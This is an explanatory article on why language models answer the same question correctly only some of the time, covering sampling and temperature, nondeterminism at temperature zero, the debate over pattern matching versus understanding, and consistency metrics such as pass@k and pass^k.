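# What inconsistent correct answers reveal about understanding in language and vision models

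## What does it mean for a model to be right only some of the time?

A language model is a program that continues text. When asked the same question in separate conversations, it may write different answers. Models that take images as well as text (vision models, for short) do the same. Usually only the wording changes when the question is easy, but on a harder question the answer itself can change, so the model is right on some tries and wrong on others. This pattern is called sporadic correctness.

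Some researchers take a model's inconsistent correct answers as a sign that it is matching patterns and does not understand, because they think a model with the right method would answer the question correctly every time. Others use the questions a model gets right only some of the time to find out what it lacks and to choose training material. Here, understanding a subject means having a method or internal model of it that gives right answers across the cases it should cover, and for the right reasons.

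### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text before the model computes scores for the next one.

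A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If y_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take two candidate tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a probability of 73% and the second 27%. At T = 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and at T = 2 it is 62 to 38. As T shrinks towards zero, the leading token takes everything. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and picks the token with the highest score, a procedure known as greedy decoding.

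Users cannot always make a model's answers less random by lowering its temperature. Anthropic's *migration guide* for its Claude models says that Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default, as Claude Opus 4.7 already did. Real Python, a programming site, gives that default as 1.0. Contributors to *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describe similar restrictions on GPT-5 and on the earlier o1, o3 and o4 families. Each response from such a model is one sample from many possible answers.

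If a model answered with a single token and gave the right one a 70% probability, it would be right 70% of the time. But most models now write out reasoning steps (also called a chain of thought) before the final answer. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so a token sampled early can determine the answer hundreds of tokens later.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for "forking tokens", which sharply change a model's final answers when they are replaced. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write one answer to a question. Then, at each token, they swapped in every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text 30 times from there. In their simplest illustration, a model is asked who the British head of state is. If it writes "The current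 year is 2021", it goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, but if it writes 2024, it names King Charles.

Two of their measured cases show how this makes a model right only some of the time. In the first, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At that token the model wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and from then on nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer. In the second, a multiple-choice physics question, the model had written down an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct option. When it stated the result, the digit 9 had a probability of 54% and the digit 8 had 29%, and the 9 led to "9.8", the familiar figure for gravity at the Earth's surface. Sampling from that point sometimes gives the right answer, but greedy decoding never does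 because it always picks the 9.

Forks were common in some tasks and absent in others. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the questions that asked the model to join the last letters of four names, 43% of those from a general knowledge test, 27% of those from a set of school word problems, and none of those about tracking a flipped coin. These percentages may not hold for current systems, because the study tested only 30 questions per task on a single model, and newer models often go back and check their own steps. The mechanism should still apply, because it follows from writing one token at a time.

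An uncertain token is a fork only if the choice changes where the text ends up. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that a model may be uncertain between "company" and "company's" when either leads to the same outcome, so searching for uncertain tokens alone turns up many false alarms. Finding the choices that matter requires rerunning the model from each candidate.

### The success rate of a question

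Researchers can observe this from outside the model by repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question many times, each time in a fresh context, and recording every answer. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie between 50 and 100. The correct answer is 10. In 20 samples, a model answers 10 thirteen times, 9 five times, and 11 twice. The share of correct answers, 13/20 or 0.65, estimates the question's success rate, written p, which is the probability that one sampled answer is correct.

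A question is unstable for a model if the model gets it right in some samples and wrong in others. If p is the probability that a sampled answer is correct, the model is sporadically correct when p is between 0 (always wrong) and 1 (always right). This probability depends on the question, the model and the settings, so it may change with a different temperature or more room for written reasoning.

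Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of p. If 13 are correct, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.82. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a question is stable, because a model with a success rate of 0.95 will get all 20 right about a third of the time.

Everything so far concerns repeated attempts at the identical question. A model can answer one wording correctly every time and still fail when the question is reworded or renumbered. The value of p also does not show whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound. A model that reached 10 by missing one prime and counting another twice would score the same as one that listed the primes correctly. People who argue about inconsistent answers often switch between consistency, the ability to handle changed questions, and the soundness of the reasoning, but evidence about one does not settle the others.

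### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Greedy decoding does not sample randomly, so it should always produce the same text from the same input, but in practice it often does not. Anthropic tells its users that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

The trouble starts with how computers do arithmetic. They store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The computer returns 0 because it rounds away the 0.1, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding the 0.1. A model does a huge number of additions for each token, and tiny differences in the sums become tiny differences in the scores.

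Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes from one request to the next. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to how graphics chips schedule parallel work. Horace He argues that this misses the main cause, because a chip that multiplies the same two tables of numbers a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies, which affects how the chip splits up its sums. The answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, which the user can't see.

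He tested the explanation by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the software was rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. This strongly supports He's account, at least on this setup. The fix does slow the software down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the fix.

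Rounding errors are tiny, and they can change a greedy choice only where two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues found one such case. Under one hardware setup, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the shifts in four models by running the same questions alongside varying sets of other requests. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. So rounding determines which answer an already uncertain model gives, but it does not cause the uncertainty.

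Such accidents are more likely when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always with greedy decoding. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes long chains of reasoning, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, it was under 2 points. Doing the arithmetic with more digits removed the variation on this test for both models. AIME has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers have a large effect on accuracy. On a 500-question test, the DeepSeek model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

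### Ten runs of five "deterministic" models

Most people use models through a company's servers and have no control over batches or chips. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured how much results vary for such users. In February 2025, they set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed, and ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, which ranged from following directions to accounting and college mathematics. They tested the models with and without worked examples in the prompt.

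Accuracy differed by as much as 15% between the best and worst of ten supposedly identical runs. No model gave consistent results on every task, and consistency varied a good deal by task. When GPT-4o was given examples, its results hardly changed between runs on following directions or putting three objects in order, but they changed a lot on college mathematics.

The study also reports a gap of "up to 70%", which is easy to misread. It does not compare two runs. For each question the researchers asked whether the model was right at least once in ten runs, and whether it was right in all ten, and the gap is the difference between those two totals. The questions that make up the difference are precisely the unstable ones. The college mathematics task has 100 questions, so the percentages there are also counts. With examples in the prompt, the results were:

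| Model | Right at least once | Median accuracy | Right all ten times | Unstable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39 | 38 | 34 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 69 | 44 | 44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50 | 22.5 | 4 | 46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 85 | 54.5 | 22 | 63 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75 | 31.5 | 3 | 72 |

Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause because they had no access to the servers. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines, without the speed optimizations that providers use, they got the same results each time, which fits He's explanation. They also found that models were less consistent when they wrote longer answers.

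All five models are now old, and hosted models do not always vary this much in ways that change the answer. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports running newer models 50 times each at temperature zero on a programming task. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced six distinct outputs under one prompt, but they differed in details such as variable names, spacing and the wording of comments, and the measured result was the same for all six.

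### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. A score of 60% could come from a model that is always right on six questions in ten and always wrong on the other four, or from one that is right 60% of the time on every question. Asking again is useless with the first model but will often turn a wrong answer from the second into a right one, though the user still has to work out which answer is right.

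Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they argue that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails randomly at the same overall rate. As a first step towards fixing this, they run each task several times and record its success rate.

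A model's total score can stay steady across repeated runs of a benchmark while it gets different questions right each time, so comparing totals is not enough. On a test of 1,000 questions, the model that is right six times in ten on every question would score within about three points of 60% on most runs, because its lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out.

Real models fall somewhere between the two extremes. GPT-4o had a median score of 69% on college mathematics. It always got 44 questions right, never got 12 right, and got the other 44 right only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much worse at mathematics, with a median of 38%, but much more consistent, with only five questions that it got right some of the time.

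## Why might unsteady answers suggest pattern matching?

One explanation for GPT-4o's mixed results in college mathematics is that the model never understood the questions it wavered on, and that its correct answers to them came from familiar patterns that happened to lead to the right place. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Anyone who understands a question answers it the same way every time.
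2. The model answers the same question in different ways.
3. So the model does not understand the question.
4. Correct answers that do not come from understanding come from matching patterns.
5. So the model's correct answers come from matching patterns.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, and repeated sampling has already confirmed step 2 for many questions. That leaves steps 1 and 4. People who make the argument usually state step 1 and take step 4 for granted.

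### The case for the argument

Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics, makes this argument most plainly in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models* (2025). He asked five chatbots two questions from his own teaching, each twice and in a new chat every time. In the first, a baseball league has enough players for six teams in its top division and six in the one below, but forms seven and five instead, and the chatbot has to say how the average quality of each division changes. It falls in both if the players who move up were above average in the lower division and are below average in the higher one. The second question was why a machine that pays $1 a year for ten years is worth more than a single payment of $10 at the end.

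Half of the 20 answers were correct. In four of the ten pairs, the same chatbot gave one right answer and one wrong one. GPT-5 first answered that the lower division would improve, then that it would get worse. Smith argues that a system that really understood a question would give essentially the same answer twice, and concludes that "LLMs are inconsistent because they are unintelligent". This argument reflects the view that models learn how words go together but not how words relate to the world, so they cannot tell true statements from false ones.

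Smith's test was very small, with two questions each asked twice, but Atil and colleagues found the same inconsistency in a much larger test. Smith's results are also awkward for this argument because Copilot, the only chatbot that answered both questions consistently, was wrong all four times.

Some linguists measure steadiness separately from accuracy. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, reported that three models performed close to chance on some language judgments and, unlike people, showed a "stark absence of response stability". In *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025), they scored larger models on accuracy and stability and concluded that the models still did not comprehend language as well as people do. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend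 all natural languages*, applied both measures to 12 languages. They asked questions such as whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that "Lucy was deceived by Mary". People scored between 94% and 98% in every language, while GPT-4o ranged from 59% in Japanese to 94% in Spanish.

Other researchers dispute the comparison with people. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026) revisits a related 2024 study and concludes that a group of models did at least as well as people. It also notes that human comprehension is prone to error, even though it feels effortless.

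Critics often call the wider pattern "jagged intelligence". In Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, summed it up as "it works when it works". In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that skill at one kind of problem usually predicts skill at similar ones in people, but not in models. In one of her examples, models did worse on a word problem about picking kiwis after researchers added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were small. She concludes that if these systems have internal models of the world, they are not like ours.

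That conclusion is weaker than Smith's, and much of the evidence for it is different in kind. The kiwi problem changes the question, so it does not test whether a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated.

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, designed a more careful test using repeated answers. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list of options, whatever the options are, so a model that favours the first option will get a question right every time if the correct answer comes first. To remove this advantage, Jeong and colleagues sent each model thousands of meaningless prompts and recorded which positions it chose. They then placed correct answers more often in the positions the model rarely picked, and asked each question five times. They read five correct answers as a sign of "stable, learned knowledge" and five wrong ones as a sign of a misconception. Mixed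 answers, in their view, show "residual randomness", meaning the model chose without full certainty.

Their own results make the last reading hard to accept as it stands. On 500 common-sense questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave mixed answers to 129 in the original layout and 43 in the adjusted one. The number it got right all five times rose from 337 to 398. Rearranging options cannot teach a model new facts, so the model probably already had the knowledge for many of those questions, and something about the original layout kept it from answering consistently.

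Five tries are also too few to show that a model's knowledge is stable, since a model that answers correctly 90% of the time will still get all five right 59% of the time. The paper lists both temperature 1 and greedy decoding among its settings, so it is unclear how much randomness affected the five tries.

In SCOPE, Jeong and colleagues assume that a model that does not know the answer will keep choosing the same wrong option. If they are right, a lack of understanding should often produce steady answers, which is nearly the opposite of what Smith's argument depends on.

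### What a shortcut does when the question stays the same

A shortcut is a rule or association that gives the right answer in familiar cases without tracking what makes it right. It might depend on a keyword, the size of the numbers or the position of an option. Those features stay the same when the identical question is repeated, so the shortcut should lead to the same answer. Its weakness should appear across variants, which are versions of the question with different wording or numbers. A model with the right method would handle them equally well.

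Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, give the example of a pupil working out (−8) − (−5). The pupil reasons that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, since there are negatives, the answer must be −3. The answer is correct, but the rule is wrong, because it also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3. A teacher who set the first problem twenty times would see −3 every time and never notice the mistake, but setting the second problem once would reveal it.

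Real pupils also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Expert raters found 343 such answers among 20,964 responses on Eedi, a mathematics teaching platform. Of these, 138 came from that subtraction problem, and another 107 came from the equation A/10 = 9/15, where pupils can reach the correct 6 by subtracting 3 from 9. The equation 2y = 24 produced hardly any, because misunderstanding it does not lead to 12 by accident. Whether a bad rule gives the right answer depends on the numbers in the question, which stay the same when the teacher asks it again.

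Models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly because they favor certain answer positions. In a pilot test, Jeong and colleagues moved the correct answers into the positions that Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. Its position preference had raised its score in the original layout, and would have kept doing so however often anyone repeated the test.

This prediction holds strictly only when a shortcut is strong enough to determine the answer. A weaker association may only make one answer more likely. In the physics question that Bigelow and colleagues studied, the calculation pointed to 8.9, the association with gravity pointed to 9.8, and the random draw decided between them. So pattern matching can contribute to unsteady answers, but usually when it conflicts with at least one other influence.

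Several processes can make answers vary, and each produces a different pattern of answers. A model that guesses blindly among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, with its wrong answers spread over the other three. A model may instead switch between competing methods, like a pupil who uses the correct rule for subtraction 60% of the time and the bad rule otherwise. On (−8) − (−5) the two rules agree, so the pupil is right every time. On (−5) − (−8) the pupil is right 60% of the time, and every wrong answer is −3. A model may also have a good method but carry it out unreliably, for example by making a mistake at one step of a long calculation on some attempts and not on others.

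| Process | Same question repeated | Wrong answers | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shortcut | Always right or always wrong | The same each time | Right on some, wrong on others |
| Blind guessing | Right at the rate of chance | Spread over the options | Right at the rate of chance |
| Competing methods | Steady where the methods agree, mixed where they differ | Mostly what the bad method gives | Success rate depends on whether the methods agree |
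| Good method, unreliable execution | Right on some tries, with occasional slips | Varied | Similar success rate if the work is equally long |

Real models will not fit these rows exactly. A guesser may favour one option, and a model that slips may repeat a common mistake. But blind guessing is the only case in which correct answers are due to chance alone, and it is easy to rule out on questions with many possible answers. For example, a model that counts primes correctly in 13 of 20 samples is not picking numbers at random.

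### Do people who understand always answer the same way?

Step 1 of the argument sets a standard that human experts do not meet. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* describes a test in which 65 participants judged some sets of handwriting twice, with a median of 70 other sets in between. Their second conclusion matched the first 68% of the time and was within one step of it on the conclusion scale 92% of the time. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that fingerprint examiners repeated most but not all of their decisions. They were mostly inconsistent about whether a print held enough information to reach a conclusion, and they were inconsistent more often on comparisons they rated as difficult.

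These findings also offer the advocates some support. Only 1% of the repeated handwriting judgments were complete reversals, whereas Smith's chatbots switched between right and wrong in four out of ten pairs. The comparison is rough because an unsure examiner can choose a conclusion in the middle of the scale, while Smith marked every answer right or wrong.

Memory also makes people look more consistent than their methods are. Someone who hears the same question twice within a minute can repeat the first answer. Smith finds it damning that a chatbot contradicts itself within seconds, but each new chat starts with no record of the last one. A fair human comparison would need people who had forgotten their first attempt.

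In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People were right 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 90%, and GPT-5.2 87%. But across all 46, the models tended to do worse on the scenarios that people found harder.

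Both did well when the soup was on the stove and poorly when it was on the table. Details that should not matter had large effects. People correctly answered that coffee on the table was getting colder 79% of the time, but did so for stew less than 1% of the time. Some of these mistakes may be sensible readings of a story, since people who mention stew and a stove usually mean that the stove is heating the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous.

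To find out whether people were guessing, the researchers tested another 70 people and later repeated the questions that each person had got wrong. A wrong answer the first time made a wrong answer the second time 3.84 times as likely. Scores on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Participants then had to explain their choices, and some defended their wrong answers. So the human errors were fairly steady, as we would expect from the schoolroom example.

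The re-test repeated only the questions that people got wrong, so it cannot show how reliably they repeat correct answers. The study did not sample the models repeatedly either. It compared the scores of the two options for the open models and took an answer at temperature zero for the others.

Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether the scenario mentioned a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to structure, such as whether something was north or south. When the researchers switched off the content-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, its pattern of answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the structure-sensitive heads had much less effect. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern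 matching in everyday reasoning, and that anyone who takes such errors as proof that models do not reason would have to say the same of people.

They also interpret sporadic errors in the opposite way to Smith. They take people's mistakes seriously because the mistakes persist, and write that if they had come and gone, it would have been tempting to dismiss them as lapses that reveal little about underlying ability. Smith takes a chatbot's wavering as the clearest evidence that it lacks understanding. An advocate of the argument needs a reason to call the same behaviour a lapse in a person and a lack of understanding in a machine. Software does not get tired or distracted, but the random draw at each token can make an attempt go wrong in much the same way.

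### Is pattern matching the opposite of understanding?

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, reject the assumption in step 4 that a correct answer comes either from understanding or from matching patterns. They replaced most of the meaningful words in ordinary texts with invented ones, but kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed". They then asked models to translate the result into English. One model recovered "He dragged a spare chair" from "He dwushed a ghanc zawk".

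Some of the texts were too recent for the models to have seen in training. One was a football report published on the day of the test, in which a player "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated this as 88 receptions for 884 yards, though it named the wrong teams. In another case, ChatGPT o3 turned a question about Dutch breakfast bacon into one about MSG. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", its translation was very close to the original, but with beef instead of pork.

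Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is a "key ingredient" of intelligence, not an alternative to it. They have published only a handful of examples so far, and the full results are still to come. But the examples are enough to show that "pattern matching" covers very different behaviours, such as favouring the first option in a list and recognising a football report from its grammar and numbers. Calling a correct answer pattern matching therefore explains little until we know which patterns the model uses and how widely they hold.

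Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a way to separate good patterns from bad ones. On this account, a system understands some property of a subject when it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities in the subject and can derive predictions from them, without relying on luck or memorised cases. A real regularity makes the data shorter to describe. In symbols, a hypothesis H compresses a body of data D when

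L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the length of a complete list of the data, L(H) the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of what the hypothesis leaves unexplained. A list of ten thousand subtraction problems with their answers would fill a book, while the rule for subtraction takes a few lines.

A shortcut can also compress the data. An image classifier that relies on the background of a picture has found a short rule, but one that fails when the background changes. So Freeborn also requires the regularity to hold in new data and under changed conditions. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and the main evidence for it is success on new cases. Inconsistent answers to a single question count against a model only to the extent that its correct answers were due to luck. Freeborn suspects that neural networks often have "fractured understanding", which is reliable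 in some areas but not unified by a few general principles. He leaves language models for separate treatment, so applying his account to them extends it.

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann argue that a language model contains many mechanisms of uneven quality working side by side, which they call polyphony. The philosopher Ben Levinstein described a similar mixture to *Communications of the ACM*, with basic models of the world operating alongside shallower rules of thumb.

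A teacher who catches a pupil adding whenever a problem contains the word "more" has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problem. Queloz and Beckmann warn against drawing the same conclusion about a model as soon as it is found using a rule of thumb, because the rule may be one part of a sound procedure. One of their examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, another uses the last digits to work out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95.

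They also deny that failure shows a lack of understanding. A sound mechanism may stay inactive, work from a garbled version of the problem, be overridden by worse ones, or not have enough room to finish. In one experiment they cite, models failed to balance parentheses until researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms, which raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. They suggest something similar could explain why GPT-4o described a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to follow it.

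The same question arose over a model that learned to predict taxi routes in Manhattan. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets, and that the model made mistakes when they forced detours. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from inside the model and traced the model's errors to the part that tracks the taxi's location. Like most of the evidence for polyphony, this comes from a model far smaller than the leading ones.

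Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its hold, meaning how reliably those mechanisms determine the model's answers. They point out that patchy results can come from shallow understanding with a firm hold or from deep understanding with a weak one, and that the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

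Repeating an identical question, though, should distinguish shallow understanding from inconsistent use of a method. The pupil with the bad subtraction rule has shallow understanding but applies the rule consistently, so gives −3 every time. A model that gives different answers to the same question is not using one method consistently. It may be using a sound method on only some attempts, or alternating between two shallow ones. Changing the numbers can help separate these cases, because a sound method should produce the right answer on some attempts whatever the numbers are, while shallow methods will succeed only with certain numbers.

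## How is consistency across repeated samples measured?

The two models in the earlier example both score 60% on a ten-question test. Model A is always right on six questions and always wrong on the other four, while model B has a 60% chance of getting each question right. Researchers use several measures to tell such models apart, and each rewards different behavior.

### At least one right, or all of them

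The measure called pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If the success rate on a question is p, one sample is wrong with probability 1 − p, and all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. So for each question

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a test is the average over its questions. With four samples per question, model A scores 0.60, because more attempts never help it on the four questions it always gets wrong. Model B scores 0.97.

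Pass@k counts a success if any of a model's k answers is right. This makes sense when a computer can check the answers, for example by running a program against a set of tests, since the user can keep whichever answer passes. It is less useful when nobody can tell which of the k answers is right. It also inflates scores on multiple-choice tests, where blind guessing among four options gives a pass@4 of 0.68 and a pass@16 of 0.99.

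The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to put the share of correct samples into the formula in place of p, but the result is too low on average. Suppose p is 0.5 and a researcher takes two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. A quarter of the time both samples are wrong and the formula gives 0. Half the time one is right and it gives 0.75, and a quarter of the time both are right and it gives 1. These estimates average 0.625.

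Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, credit Chen and colleagues (2021) with an estimator that avoids this bias. The researcher takes n samples, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate is the chance that k of those samples, picked at random, include at least one correct answer:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

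Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the two-sample example, one right answer out of two now gives an estimate of 1 instead of 0.75, and the average estimate is exactly 0.75.

The opposite measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k samples are correct. For each question

pass^k = p^k

and the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Model A again scores 0.60 for k = 4, but model B falls to 0.13. Pass^k rewards a model that users can rely on every time, so it suits an agent that issues refunds or changes bookings without anyone checking its work.

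For model B, the gap between pass@k and pass^k widens as k grows. At k = 8, its pass@k is 0.999 and its pass^k is 0.017, so a developer could make it look good or bad by choosing the measure and the value of k. Model A scores 0.60 on both measures for every k.

### Between the extremes

G-Pass@k lets the researcher decide how many of the k samples must be correct. It uses a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and it is the probability that at least τk of the samples are correct, rounded up to a whole number. With m for that number, the formula for each question is

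G-Pass@k = Σ_{j=m}^{k} C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j)

where each term is the probability of exactly j correct answers. A threshold of 1 gives pass^k, and one low enough to require a single correct answer gives pass@k. For k = 4, model B scores 0.82 if half the samples must be correct and 0.48 if three-quarters must be. A variant called mG-Pass@k averages the scores over thresholds from one-half to 1.

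To estimate G-Pass@k from n samples with c correct, researchers use the same idea of picking k samples at random:

G-Pass@k ≈ Σ_{j=m}^{k} C(c, j) C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

In the earlier example of counting primes, the model was right in 13 of 20 samples. Those 20 samples give an estimated pass@4 of 0.99, a G-Pass@4 of 0.90 at a threshold of one-half and 0.56 at three-quarters, and a pass^4 of 0.15.

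Another approach is to divide pass^k by pass@k. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this ratio "stability" in *Sequent-Prover* and calculate it with k = 4. It compares how many questions a model gets right every time with how many it gets right at least once. Model A's stability is 1 and model B's is 0.13. The ratio doesn't measure how many questions a model can answer, so a model that was always right on one question in ten and always wrong on the rest would also have a stability of 1.

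Rabanser and colleagues measure what they call outcome consistency, which treats steady failure as just as consistent as steady success. It is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

This measure equals 1 when p is 0 or 1 and falls to 0 when p is 0.5. The formula comes from the variance of a right-or-wrong result, p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5. Model A scores 1 and model B scores 0.04.

A model that fails every task also gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so the score means little without accuracy. Consistent failure may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest instead that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

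Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two tests of AI agents. Using only five runs makes a model look more consistent than it is. For a task with a success rate of exactly 0.5, the true consistency score is 0, but the average score from five runs is 0.2, because five results can never split evenly and often split four to one or five to zero by chance. Model B would average 0.23 instead of 0.04. Multiplying the estimated variance by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, removes this bias. Readers also found a mistake in how a preprint of the study calculated outcome consistency, so some early figures should be treated with care.

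The scores are not fully comparable between models either. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models did not support this setting and ran at their defaults. Answers from the zero-temperature models therefore varied only because of things like rounding and server load, while answers from the reasoning models also varied because of random token sampling.

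In GAIA, a test of general assistants with three levels of difficulty, consistency usually rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. The formula might suggest instead that consistency would be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, since a model nearly always passes easy tasks and nearly always fails hard ones. Average difficulty is evidently a poor guide to which tasks a particular model will perform inconsistently on.

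### When the wrong answers matter too

The measures so far record only whether each answer is right. Entropy also takes account of how the answers spread out. If q_a is the share of samples that give answer a, the entropy of the answers is

H = −Σ_a q_a log₂ q_a

in units called bits. It is 0 when every sample gives the same answer and 1 bit when the samples split evenly between two answers. It is highest when every possible answer is equally common, which gives 2 bits for four options.

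In the prime example, the model gave the correct answer in 13 of 20 samples, "9" in five and "11" in two, so the entropy of its answers is 1.24 bits. If all seven wrong answers had been "9", the entropy would have been 0.93 bits. The success rate is 0.65 in both cases, but the entropy is higher when the wrong answers vary than when the model repeats one mistake.

Researchers don't need to know the correct answer to calculate entropy or the collision index, which is based on how often two samples agree, so they can use both measures on questions without labeled answers. But a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets the same entropy as one that is always right.

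The table compares the two models on every measure, with k = 4. The entropy figures assume four options per question. They are ranges because a success rate does not determine which wrong answers a model gives.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@4 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| G-Pass@4, at least half correct | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| G-Pass@4, at least three-quarters correct | 0.60 | 0.48 |
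| pass^4 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| pass^4 / pass@4 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Average answer entropy | 0 to 0.63 bits | 0.97 to 1.61 bits |

None of these measures assesses how the model reached its answers. CoT-Pass@K is meant to do so by counting a sample only if its written reasoning is also correct. Rabanser and colleagues instead compared the actions their agents took. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order, so a consistent outcome does not mean that an agent followed the same sequence of actions each time.

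### How pass^k reveals a mixture

Pass^k can show that a model answers some questions more reliably than others, even when a study reports only totals. If every question had the same success rate, pass^4 would equal the average accuracy raised to the fourth power. When success rates differ, pass^4 is higher, because the questions with high rates contribute most of the all-correct results. It can never exceed the average accuracy, and it equals that average only if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, as model A does.

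In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents for customer-service tasks, in which an agent succeeds if it leaves a company's database in exactly the right state. On retail tasks, one version of their larger model, LOGIGEN-32B, scored a pass^k of 81.6% at k = 1 and 56.1% at k = 4. They take this drop as a sign of a gap between what the model can do and what it does reliably.

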